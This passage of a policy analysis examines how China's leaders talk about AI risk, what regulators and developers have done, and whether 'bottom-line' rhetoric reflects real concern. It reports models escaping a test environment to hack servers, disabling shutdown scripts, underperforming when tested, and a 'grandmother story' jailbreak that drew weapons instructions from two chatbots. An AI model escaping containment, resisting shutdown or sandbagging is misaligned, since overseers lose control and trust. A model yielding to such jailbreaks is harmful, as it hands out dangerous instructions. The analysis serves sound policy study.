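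Xi's article also reached lower levels of the hierarchy. On 12 June the party committee of Jishou University, in Hunan province, made it the first item on its agenda. The members' study pack was labelled "internal material", but it reproduced a public Xinhua report.

The July speeches reached officials even faster. Hubei Daily (2026) printed Xi's science conference speech the next morning, and Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026) announced a booklet edition within a week. People's Daily (2026) carried the Shanghai speech in its overseas edition a day after he gave it.

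News outlets emphasised different parts of the speech. Chongqing's official news portal put "always under human control" in a headline on the day of the speech. Xinhua's short English summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), also included those words, but it left out the monitoring system and the remark about forestalling loss of control, so foreigners who relied on it missed the newest part of the speech.

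Two days after the speech, Xinhua published a longer commentary that used Xi's heading on risk as its title. The commentary used "safety bottom line" four times and never used "bottom-line thinking". Its examples of what could go wrong were biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data. Xinhua also assured readers that the aim was not to shackle AI's development.

On 24 July, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website used the same language about a much more dramatic danger. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentary called the ban on direct internet access the test's "bottom line", which the models had crossed. It repeated Xi's sentence on monitoring, warning, response and human control almost word for word, and called for clear limits on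 what AI agents may decide.

The website commentary also used the incident to criticise the United States for caring too little about safety, so its author had a political reason to make the danger vivid. The commentary ranks well below a *People's Daily* editorial. Still, these two commentaries appeared within a week of each other and used the same formula for both biased algorithms and a model that breaks out of a test, so an official who repeats the formula could mean either.

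Old wording stayed in use alongside the new. An essay in the *People's Daily* on 16 June 2026 called AI a key variable in national security, citing Xi's 2018 sentence about potential risks. Another essay in the paper, on 1 December, opened with his Shanghai line about risk awareness. It described safety and controllability as increasingly a precondition for high-quality AI development, much as Xi had called security the prerequisite for development in April 2014. The risk-awareness line had therefore lasted at least four and a half months in the party's main newspaper.

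### What the provinces repeated

After the April 2025 study session, provincial leaders made declarations of position. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*, from the China Media Project, reports that Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions. Zhejiang's party secretary, Wang Hao, promised to "build a new computing power system and accelerate AI+ initiatives". "AI+" is the government's name for spreading AI through the rest of the economy.

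Wang's quoted promise does not mention risk. But Wang has more reason than most provincial leaders to think about what a powerful model might do, because DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading AI developers, have their headquarters in Zhejiang.

The official summary made it easy to emphasize development. Its title called for self-reliance, a focus on applications and the "healthy and orderly development" of AI, and the paragraph on risk came second to last. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a study guide for the university's staff and students, listed the session under that title as the third of twelve required items. Someone who read only the list would learn that the session was about development but would not see the paragraph on risk. The optional readings included an article by Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, on seizing the historic opportunity of AI.

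Provincial leaders also have practical reasons to prefer the language about development. A computing centre brings investment and gives them a measurable result to report. A province that promises an emergency response system for AI takes on a duty that the central government has not yet defined, and its leaders could be blamed if the system fails.

The sample is too small to show that provinces ignored the warnings about risk. It covers three of 31 provincial-level governments, and Lingua Sinica quotes only one leader. The article was illustrating how quickly officials show alignment, so it may have left out a sentence about safety from the same meeting. Officials in Jilin and Shandong might have repeated the whole paragraph on risk.

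The provincial work reports of early 2026 are a better test, because every province issues one and they cover similar subjects. A researcher could check whether each report that promises computing power or "AI+" also includes "secure, reliable, and controllable" or the monitoring phrase. The reports came out before *Qiushi* published "technological loss of control" and before the Shanghai speech, so the absence of that newer language would not be evidence of selective repetition. If most reports also included the 2025 risk language, Wang Hao's sentence would look like one journalist's selection. If they included only the development language, that would suggest that provinces had chosen to repeat that part of Xi's message and leave out the risks.

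## What China has done about AI risk

By December 2026 China had binding rules on the content that AI services produce, and mostly voluntary guidance on AI that escapes human control. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is responsible for most of both. It registers AI models, runs campaigns against misuse and oversees the committee that writes the main safety standards.

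| Measure | Legal force | Enforced by | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing before release | Binding | CAC | Political and other harmful content |
| Labels on AI-generated content, September 2025 | Binding | CAC | Deception |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Law without new duties | Nobody in particular | Development, ethics, risk monitoring |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Instructions to governments | Higher levels of government | Emergencies of every kind |
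| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | CAC and other agencies | Security flaws, agents out of control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Voluntary | Nobody directly | Everything from bias to loss of control |
| Companies' safety commitments, since December 2024 | Voluntary | The companies | Severe risks from advanced models |

### Registration and testing before release

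A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file (备案) the model with the CAC and show that it meets the regulator's standards. The current testing standard took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the China Media Project, developers must filter their training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 risks in every language the service supports.

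The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity and national security. Some of the other risks are similar to those that worry foreign regulators. One of the organisations that drafted the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which suggest how broadly developers should interpret the political items. In these questions, Taiwan's democratisation counts as undermining national unity, and academic research as a possible form of extremism.

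Alex Colville, who wrote the China Media Project's article, asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied only that the government was working hard to protect every ethnic group's culture. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also promoted the government's own. This was a small test, but the answers closely matched what the standard calls for.

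The host of Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI* pointed out that in 2025 China's duty to test public models before release was stronger than any American requirement. But a developer can pass these tests without measuring whether its model could help someone make a pathogen or could evade its operators. The filing rules also cover only services for the public in China, so a laboratory can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing it. A model could already escape its developers' control at that stage.

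Other binding rules also concern everyday use. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry visible or embedded labels. A regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final version strengthened protections for children but softened several other requirements.

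### The campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC enforces its rules partly through campaigns. Every year it runs a series called Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright") against online problems it has singled out. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI. By June it had reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts, and removing over 960,000 pieces of content.

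The campaign that began in April 2026 was much larger. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), from the state news site China.org.cn, summarizes the first phase, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the second phase's results up to early September.

| | First phase, reported 6 July | Second phase, reported 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unregistered models, weak safety checks, poisoned data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
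| Products dealt with | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 websites and apps |
| Content removed | Over 6 million pieces | Over 5.61 million pieces |
| Accounts punished | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

The regulator also took nine open-source datasets offline in the first phase. Local offices chose their own methods, as they do in other campaigns. Beijing's office told platforms to improve their systems for detecting banned material, and Shanghai's pushed them to audit themselves. The CAC's published cases included accounts that impersonated public figures with cloned faces and voices. 新华网's *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026) adds that some offenders used AI to make distorted versions of classic works.

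The first phase is good evidence that the CAC enforces registration. It also suggests that many companies had been ignoring the rules. The 14,000 total includes products with poor filters or missing labels, so we can't tell how many companies had skipped registration.

Some companies changed their procedures. Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI services had registered and whether they labelled their output. DeepSeek added algorithms to check its training data for signs of tampering. Several app stores rechecked apps they had already approved. Changes like these could outlast the campaign, as the air monitoring network outlasted the first years of the war on pollution.

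All of this comes from the regulator, however, and the number of deletions measures its effort, not how much illegal material remains. Monitors kept recording power plants' emissions after inspections, so researchers could tell that emissions rose again, but nobody has a comparable measure of AI misuse. The sixfold increase in removals between the first phases of the two campaigns could mean that the CAC worked harder or that people were producing far more AI content.

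The campaign did little about severe risks. Its most relevant target was data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, because this could make the model behave dangerously in ways developers fail to notice. The rest of the campaign mostly targeted fraud, indecency, false information and missing paperwork.

### New laws with few new duties

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, and added an article on AI. The article promises state support for research, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that it introduced no new legal requirements. A regulator could not use it to punish a company for failing to test a model's dangerous abilities.

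The Central Committee's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan similarly called for full implementation of "AI+" and for better laws, policies and ethical rules on AI. They also listed AI among the new fields in which the state should strengthen its national security capacity. Officials can satisfy these instructions by writing rules on content alone.

China is still preparing a general AI law. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI affairs, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. Officials have since announced plans to cover the whole life cycle of AI, according to Thorbecke's newspaper column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). At least three groups of legal scholars have written model laws,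 but these have no official force.

The guidelines on AI agents come closer to regulating loss of control. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as booking travel or editing files. Early in 2026 several government agencies issued warnings about one agent, OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In May the CAC and other agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block an agent's improper behaviour, and to recover from it. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws.

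An agent that deletes the wrong files is also out of control in this sense, so the phrase covers much more than catastrophe. But the same precautions would help with both, because a company that can quickly stop an agent when it damages a customer's records is better prepared to stop one that does something worse.

### Planning for an AI emergency

When the government revised its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, it listed AI security incidents alongside dangers such as earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese law treats prevention and early detection as part of emergency response, so the plan gives officials a reason to monitor AI before anything goes wrong.

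A general emergency plan is supposed to cover everything, and an "AI security incident" could be a data leak or a fault in a hospital's computers. So the list doesn't necessarily mean that the government thinks AI could soon cause mass casualties, though some foreign observers infer that it does.

A later standard on AI emergency response set out procedures and gave institutions a basis for carrying them out. Concordia AI found that it only briefly mentioned frontier risks, the severe dangers posed by the most advanced models. But responding to a dangerous model would differ from responding to a data leak. Officials would need to know who may order a company to switch the model off, how quickly the company must obey, and what to do if copies are already running elsewhere. Zhejiang could carry out its typhoon evacuation in July 2026 because its officials had settled the equivalent questions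 about storms long before.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Severe risks feature most prominently in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies do not have to follow. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance, published the first version in September 2024 and has revised it every September since.

In the first version, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control. In the second version, from 2025, it added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version also covered terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee recommended keeping sensitive data on these weapons out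 of training, and building circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) relies less on hypothetical cases. It describes models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The committee warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads. It calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks.

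Loss of control was in all three versions, though Thorbecke presents it as an addition in version 3.0. The bigger changes are the reported incidents and the separate sections on agents and robots.

The framework also calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), the phrase party writers use for development. Its long list of risks includes biased algorithms, leaks of personal data, and foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips. A company or ministry could therefore do a lot of work on "AI safety" under the framework without reducing the danger of a model that deceives its testers.

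Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television in September that the framework was not mandatory but that regulators could use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. 杭州网 published the transcript as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

The framework can also lead to binding standards. Four months after the first version, TC260 issued a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and within another nine months some of those on labelling AI content were in force. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster than the United States does with similar guidance. They also observe that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and the early labelling standards fit that pattern. But labels are easier to design than a test for whether a model is hiding its abilities,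 so finishing them early doesn't prove that regulators will neglect the harder standards.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, has acknowledged a gap in testing. He said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional tests of safety guardrails, and checks for polluted training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. His admission is informative because he works for the agency and spoke as it launched its own framework.

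### Who could test a dangerous model

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry.

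The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the emergency management expert Xue Lan. In mid-2025 it mainly represented China abroad, and it also advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, and it had no visible power to impose rules on developers. Its leaders' claim to have government support was credible, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship with the government.

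Several members do test models on their own, including Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Some of their tests concern China's national image, and others cover dangers such as models helping people make toxic chemicals. Early in 2026 the academy added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. Officials still worry about more ordinary problems too. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that a new state-led benchmark was aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers.

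TC260's new working group on AI safety standards may prove more important than the association, because the CAC can make the group's standards a condition of registration. Zhou Bowen, who also runs Shanghai AI Lab, heads the group. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* called the lab one of the Chinese organisations most concerned about safety. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that over 350 people from more than 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards.

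Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that currently, in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing AI models often lack the power to regulate them, while the agencies that can regulate them lack specialists. China's banking regulator, by contrast, could measure shadow lending and fine the banks responsible.

The experts also disagree about what is urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control, but made this a medium-to-low priority for governance. It thought the danger was unlikely in the near term.

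### Public money for AI and for safety

The state's spending on AI development is easy to find. In January 2025 the third national chip fund put about 60 billion of its 344 billion yuan into a new fund for AI companies. Much of the rest is for semiconductors in general rather than AI. The State Council has also set a clear target for development, which is for 70 per cent of China's society and economy to be using AI by 2027.

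Safety spending is much harder to separate out. Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both build models and study their dangers, often with the same staff and computers. Comparing safety spending with development spending would require deciding how much of each laboratory's budget to count as safety, and whether to include censorship, since one test may check for both political statements and instructions for making weapons.

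Public spending would be an incomplete measure in any case, because the government makes companies pay for much of the work, including writing the 2,000 test questions, filtering the data and labelling the output. Low public spending on safety would therefore not by itself prove that the government was indifferent. Requiring companies to test for severe risks would cost the state little, so the lack of such a requirement in the registration standard is better evidence of the government's priorities than any budget figure.

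### What developers have done

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a safety pledge that included testing their models. The signatories renewed it under CnAISDA in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that some Chinese companies also signed international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that none had fulfilled them.

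Developers published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, or about 31 models, according to an analysis cited by Thorbecke. Many of the others were probably small or early models that posed little danger, so the figure somewhat exaggerates the gap in reporting. A company can also run tests and keep the results private, but outsiders then have no way to check them.

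Some safeguards were also weak. In late 2025 the China Media Project got instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It disguised the request as a story told by a grandmother, a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. The researchers needed about five minutes, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute needed up to seven hours to break some of the models it tested. The tests were not identical, so the times are only roughly comparable.

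DeepSeek and Alibaba had therefore trained their models to be careful about Uyghur culture but had not blocked an old, well-known way to get weapons instructions. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Colville asked the Uyghur question directly but used a trick to get the weapons instructions. Still, the result is what one would expect if developers work hardest on the risks the regulator tests for.

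More serious failures followed in 2026. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British institute. Concordia AI, which monitors advanced models, reported in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

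In the autumn, companies began to do more. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with independent tests of frontier risks, and was the first major Chinese AI company to do so. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3 in stages.

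Moonshot's decision is the clearest case of restraint, because it made the product less capable for some paying customers. Alibaba kept its most powerful new model closed, but it could have done so for commercial reasons. No law is known to have required any of these steps, so a company under pressure from competitors could reverse them in its next release.

Many of China's leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. This limits the CAC's usual methods. It can remove an app from every Chinese store within days, as it did with thousands of products in 2026, but it can't recall a model that people abroad have already copied. A test of these models for severe risks would have to happen before release, when the regulator currently checks mainly for forbidden content.

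## Whether bottom-line language about AI is ritual or reasoning about rare disasters

China's regulators check AI models for forbidden political content much more thoroughly than for the ability to escape human control. That gives sceptics a reason to doubt Xi's warnings about "loss of control". Their argument would run like this:

1. Party leaders talk about bottom lines and risk prevention in connection with nearly every hazard, from floods to bad loans.
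2. Officials have to repeat the leaders' language whether or not they believe it.
3. They often repeat it without doing anything about the hazard.
4. Therefore, such language about AI shows no special concern about rare disasters.

This reading is a reconstruction, since no published author seems to defend all of it. Alex Colville of the China Media Project comes closest. He wants foreigners to judge Beijing's rhetoric by "observable safety failures", but he thinks the rhetoric is meant to raise China's standing in the world. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, from an Australian think tank, concedes that Xi "said all the right words" in Shanghai but calls China's efforts largely self-serving. Both accuse Chinese leaders of ulterior motives, whereas officials performing a ritual need no motive beyond obedience.

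The conclusion could also mean that the leaders are not concerned, or only that their words are poor evidence of concern. The premises could at most establish the weaker claim. A doctor who tells every patient to stop smoking may be especially worried about one of them, even though the advice doesn't show it.

### Do leaders talk this way about every hazard?

Chinese leaders apply "bottom-line thinking" to many risks, including finance, city debt and typhoons. In April 2025 the Politburo applied it to the trade war with the United States, telling officials to prepare full contingency plans.

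But the summary of that month's Politburo study session on AI left the term out, as did Xi's other main statements on AI, so leaders do not automatically attach it to every subject. This weakens the sceptic's premise. It also gives little support to the view that Xi fears an AI catastrophe, because he has mostly kept this warning, one of the party's gravest, for other subjects.

Leaders' language about AI has also changed more than a fixed ritual would. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes Xi's speech to scientists on 8 July as a shift from the view that AI "might go wrong" to one that it "is going wrong". In DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai conference, Xiaomeng Lu linked the greater attention to safety to the progress of Chinese models. While Chinese models lagged behind American ones, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem.

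We would expect this if leaders were responding to the technology. But Lu also pointed out that a country with leading models gains more by looking responsible, and she left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

A phrase's position in a document can help show what it refers to. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) applied this to the plenum decision of July 2024, which called for a system to oversee AI safety. The clause is in a subsection on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. The decision covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship.

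Official commentary on the decision was less clear. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. The clause's position shows that the drafters classed AI with disasters, but not that they had thought about any particular AI disaster, since they might also list a hazard that nobody had studied closely.

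### Does compulsory repetition make the words empty?

Ministers and provincial leaders must repeat Xi's phrases, so their repetition is weak evidence of what they believe, as with other political rituals. But Xi does not have to repeat anyone's phrases, and some Chinese scientists warned about AI before leaders gave them a phrase to repeat.

One of them was Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human, might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed people, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Andrew Yao began to mention similar risks around 2020. In October 2023 he and Xue Lan joined foreign scientists in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. No Chinese leader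 had made that demand, so obedience cannot explain why they did.

The leaders may have diplomatic reasons for talking about safety. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo last updated in October 2026, includes many of their statements. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligent AI. MIRI reads the statements as evidence of a consistent willingness to engage on global governance since at least 2017. In 2023, for example, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2024 Xi publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

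Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), with two members of Concordia AI, was similarly hopeful. Its introduction described the Chinese government as well aware of the risks and working on them.

The memo makes a good case that Beijing wants to take part in international talks, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese leaders worry about disasters, because officials addressed nearly all of the government statements in it to foreigners. China had other reasons to make them. The Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which China signed in November 2023, placed no new requirements on the country. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials were afraid of exclusion from international rule-making, so signing also protected their place in it. MIRI also collected only encouraging statements, and the memo leaves out the foreign ministry's dismissal of a proposed AI slowdown, which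 came a month before the update.

Some of the warnings in the memo are about likely dangers rather than rare ones. At Davos in January 2025, the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "grey rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore, as opposed to a "black swan", which is an improbable one. If Ding meant what he said, he thought harm from an AI race was fairly likely. Leaders could therefore be concerned about AI even if sceptics are right that they are not thinking about tail risks.

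TC260's safety framework is the main official text in the memo addressed to Chinese companies, but it serves more than one purpose. Expert commentary on the 2025 version gave two different but compatible reasons for it. The Straits Times reports that, according to a commentary on the internet regulator's website, the aim was to prevent a loss of control that threatened human survival. Colville quotes another passage of official commentary, according to which the framework would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

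### Concern about a different danger

Leaders may be sincere in their warnings but worried about something other than runaway AI. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that the main debate in China is between control and speed, rather than between safety and speed as in the United States. "Control" here means the party's command of information, data and social order.

Lee's best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He called for stronger party leadership, tighter management of data, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI down. Lee therefore asks whose control Xi means by "human control".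 An official could apply the phrase to a chatbot that criticises the party.

Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, also doubted that Xi's speech showed concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. An essay in the party's main theory journal led her to think the party leaned towards a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement in a world full of AI.

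Chen's example could itself be a tail risk. Most fake videos do little harm, but one that set off an uprising would be a disaster for the party. He may therefore be reasoning about how to protect the party's rule from a rare catastrophe. But the precautions he would choose, such as censorship and labels on synthetic video, would do little to stop a model that hides its abilities from testers.

Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) offers another reason to take the language seriously without reading it as fear of runaway AI. It applies the theory that people become more willing to accept unusual measures and spending when a government presents an issue as a security threat. Zeng argued that the central government was presenting AI this way to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about China's technological weakness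 and the survival of its political system made the message persuasive.

On this account, words lead to action, but much of that action aims to help China catch up. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often quote a party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", so a province that builds a computing centre can claim to be protecting the country. Zeng also warned that the strategy could backfire by turning China inward and damaging its AI industry.

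*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) found that ChatGPT made Chinese leaders worry about losing ground to the United States and about threats to the party's ideology. They introduced rules on generative AI to preserve stability. This action is a problem for the ritual theory, but the leaders' worries support the sceptic's narrower claim that security language about AI need not express concern about rare accidents.

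### Does inaction show indifference?

Chinese officials often fail to act on slogans about preventing other risks, but not always. Cities promised to restrain their debts and kept borrowing, whereas banking regulators shrank shadow lending when they had the power to punish banks.

For AI, Colville bases his doubts on the behaviour of the models. Besides the weapons instructions his organisation obtained, he found in DeepSeek's own technical papers that users could talk its model out of its safeguards up to three times as often as they could with equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The company said a separate risk control system had solved the problem, but the China Media Project ran its tests on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably working. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports a similar weakness in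 Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, which refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

Colville also points to self-driving cars. In September 2025 a co-founder of Hello Auto said safety was a priority. Within months, one of the company's test vehicles ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province. Colville argues that provinces have often ignored safety rules to satisfy the central government's demands for growth, and he expects "China first, not safety first". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

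Failures are useful evidence because they don't depend on what officials say. But they measure how well companies build safeguards, which is only loosely related to what leaders fear. American developers also have serious failures, and a government that neglects road accidents could still take epidemics seriously. The weapons instructions are stronger evidence because OpenAI had already blocked the trick that produced them, and Chinese companies could probably have done the same if regulators had insisted.

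Several researchers connected with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, take a middle position. In their October 2025 article for AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest asked whether China's new safety association was a serious commitment or "mostly talk". An official from the powerful state planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it. One of its members, Shanghai AI Lab, was testing models for the same severe risks as British and American researchers, and used the British institute's software. But the association had no staff or budget of its own, and no website in Chinese.

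They concluded that the association had done little of substance about global risks, and that safety came second to development and growth. They wrote that it would be stronger evidence of the leaders' attention if the association took on more duties inside China.

Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, was equally cautious in an interview with the China Media Project, saying "we don't really know" how leaders understand AI. He suggested looking at whom they listen to, such as Andrew Yao, who received a personal letter from Xi. But the letter congratulated Yao on twenty years of work in China, so it shows that Xi respects him but not that Xi shares his fears about AI.

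Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes long technical conversations as a source of evidence between words and deeds. Americans cannot simply believe a Chinese official who tells them his government takes a risk "very seriously", but in such a conversation they can usually tell whether his side has thought hard about it. They might ask questions that a memorised phrase cannot answer, such as which models the Chinese side has tested, what result would cause alarm and who would hear about it.

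Sheehan acknowledges that good answers would still not guarantee action. An expert in the delegation might know the tests well while his ministry ignored them. Outsiders also have to rely on what the participants choose to report. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that from Washington's perspective, a safety pledge without outside verification offers little reassurance, "however sincere it may be".

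### How much the words are worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

P(concern given evidence) = P(concern) × P(evidence given concern) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China's leaders have a strategic concern about rare AI disasters, and a 70 per cent chance that their language is ritual. The observer expects them to use safety phrases 95 per cent of the time if they are concerned and 85 per cent of the time if they are not. All the numbers here are illustrative. When the leaders use such a phrase, the calculation is:

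- Concern and the phrase: 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285
- Ritual and the phrase: 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595
- Probability of concern: 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.595) = 32 per cent

The phrase moves the observer by only two percentage points. Now suppose the government does something costly, such as forbidding the release of a profitable model because it tried to evade its testers. The observer expects an action like this with a probability of 50 per cent if the leaders are concerned and 10 per cent if they are not:

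- Concern and the action: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15
- Ritual and the action: 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07
- Probability of concern: 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.07) = 68 per cent

The action is stronger evidence of concern than the phrase because it is five times as likely under concern as under ritual, while the phrase is only 1.12 times as likely. On the same assumptions, seeing no such action would lower the probability of concern from 30 to 19 per cent, which does not rule concern out. Complete silence about safety would lower it to about 13 per cent, so the absence of the phrase can be more informative than its presence.

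Officials copy the phrase from the same speech, so ten uses may be hardly stronger evidence of concern than one. If the observer instead treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence, the probability of concern would rise to 57 per cent. Repetition may also add little evidence in a collection like MIRI's, in which several of the statements express one diplomatic position.

New wording can be better evidence of real concern than familiar wording. Few officials were under pressure to talk about "loss of control" before Xi did, so his first use of the term is better evidence than another use of "secure, reliable, and controllable". The more likely he was to use the term for diplomatic effect, the smaller that advantage is.

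Actions can also be weak evidence of what leaders fear. A rule that makes companies filter political content is about as likely whether or not leaders fear runaway AI, so it should barely change an observer's estimate of whether they do. Some laws even work much like slogans. Zhang (2024) argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that recent Chinese AI rules gave the public little protection and mattered more as a way to inform and coordinate the AI industry.

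### Four tests of tail-risk reasoning

An action is strong evidence that a government is reasoning about rare disasters only if a government that was not doing so would be unlikely to take it. Four kinds of action come close to meeting this standard.

Officials who take a tail risk seriously have to describe scenarios precisely enough to decide how much prevention is justified. Even if they can't agree on a probability, they can agree on a threshold. For example, they could bar companies from releasing any model that helps a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen.

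TC260's framework describes scenarios in some detail, including a sudden leap in intelligence, but does not assign them probabilities. Shanghai AI Lab's framework goes further by setting "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. The lab is state-backed, but its lines do not bind other developers. The government may have its own thresholds in internal documents, so the lack of published ones is only weak evidence that its bottom-line language is ritual.

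**Precautions that slow growth.** Accepting slower growth as a precaution is a harder test of bottom-line language than spending money. China's leaders seemed to get a chance to pass that test in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay proposing that companies slow the development of new models. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script".

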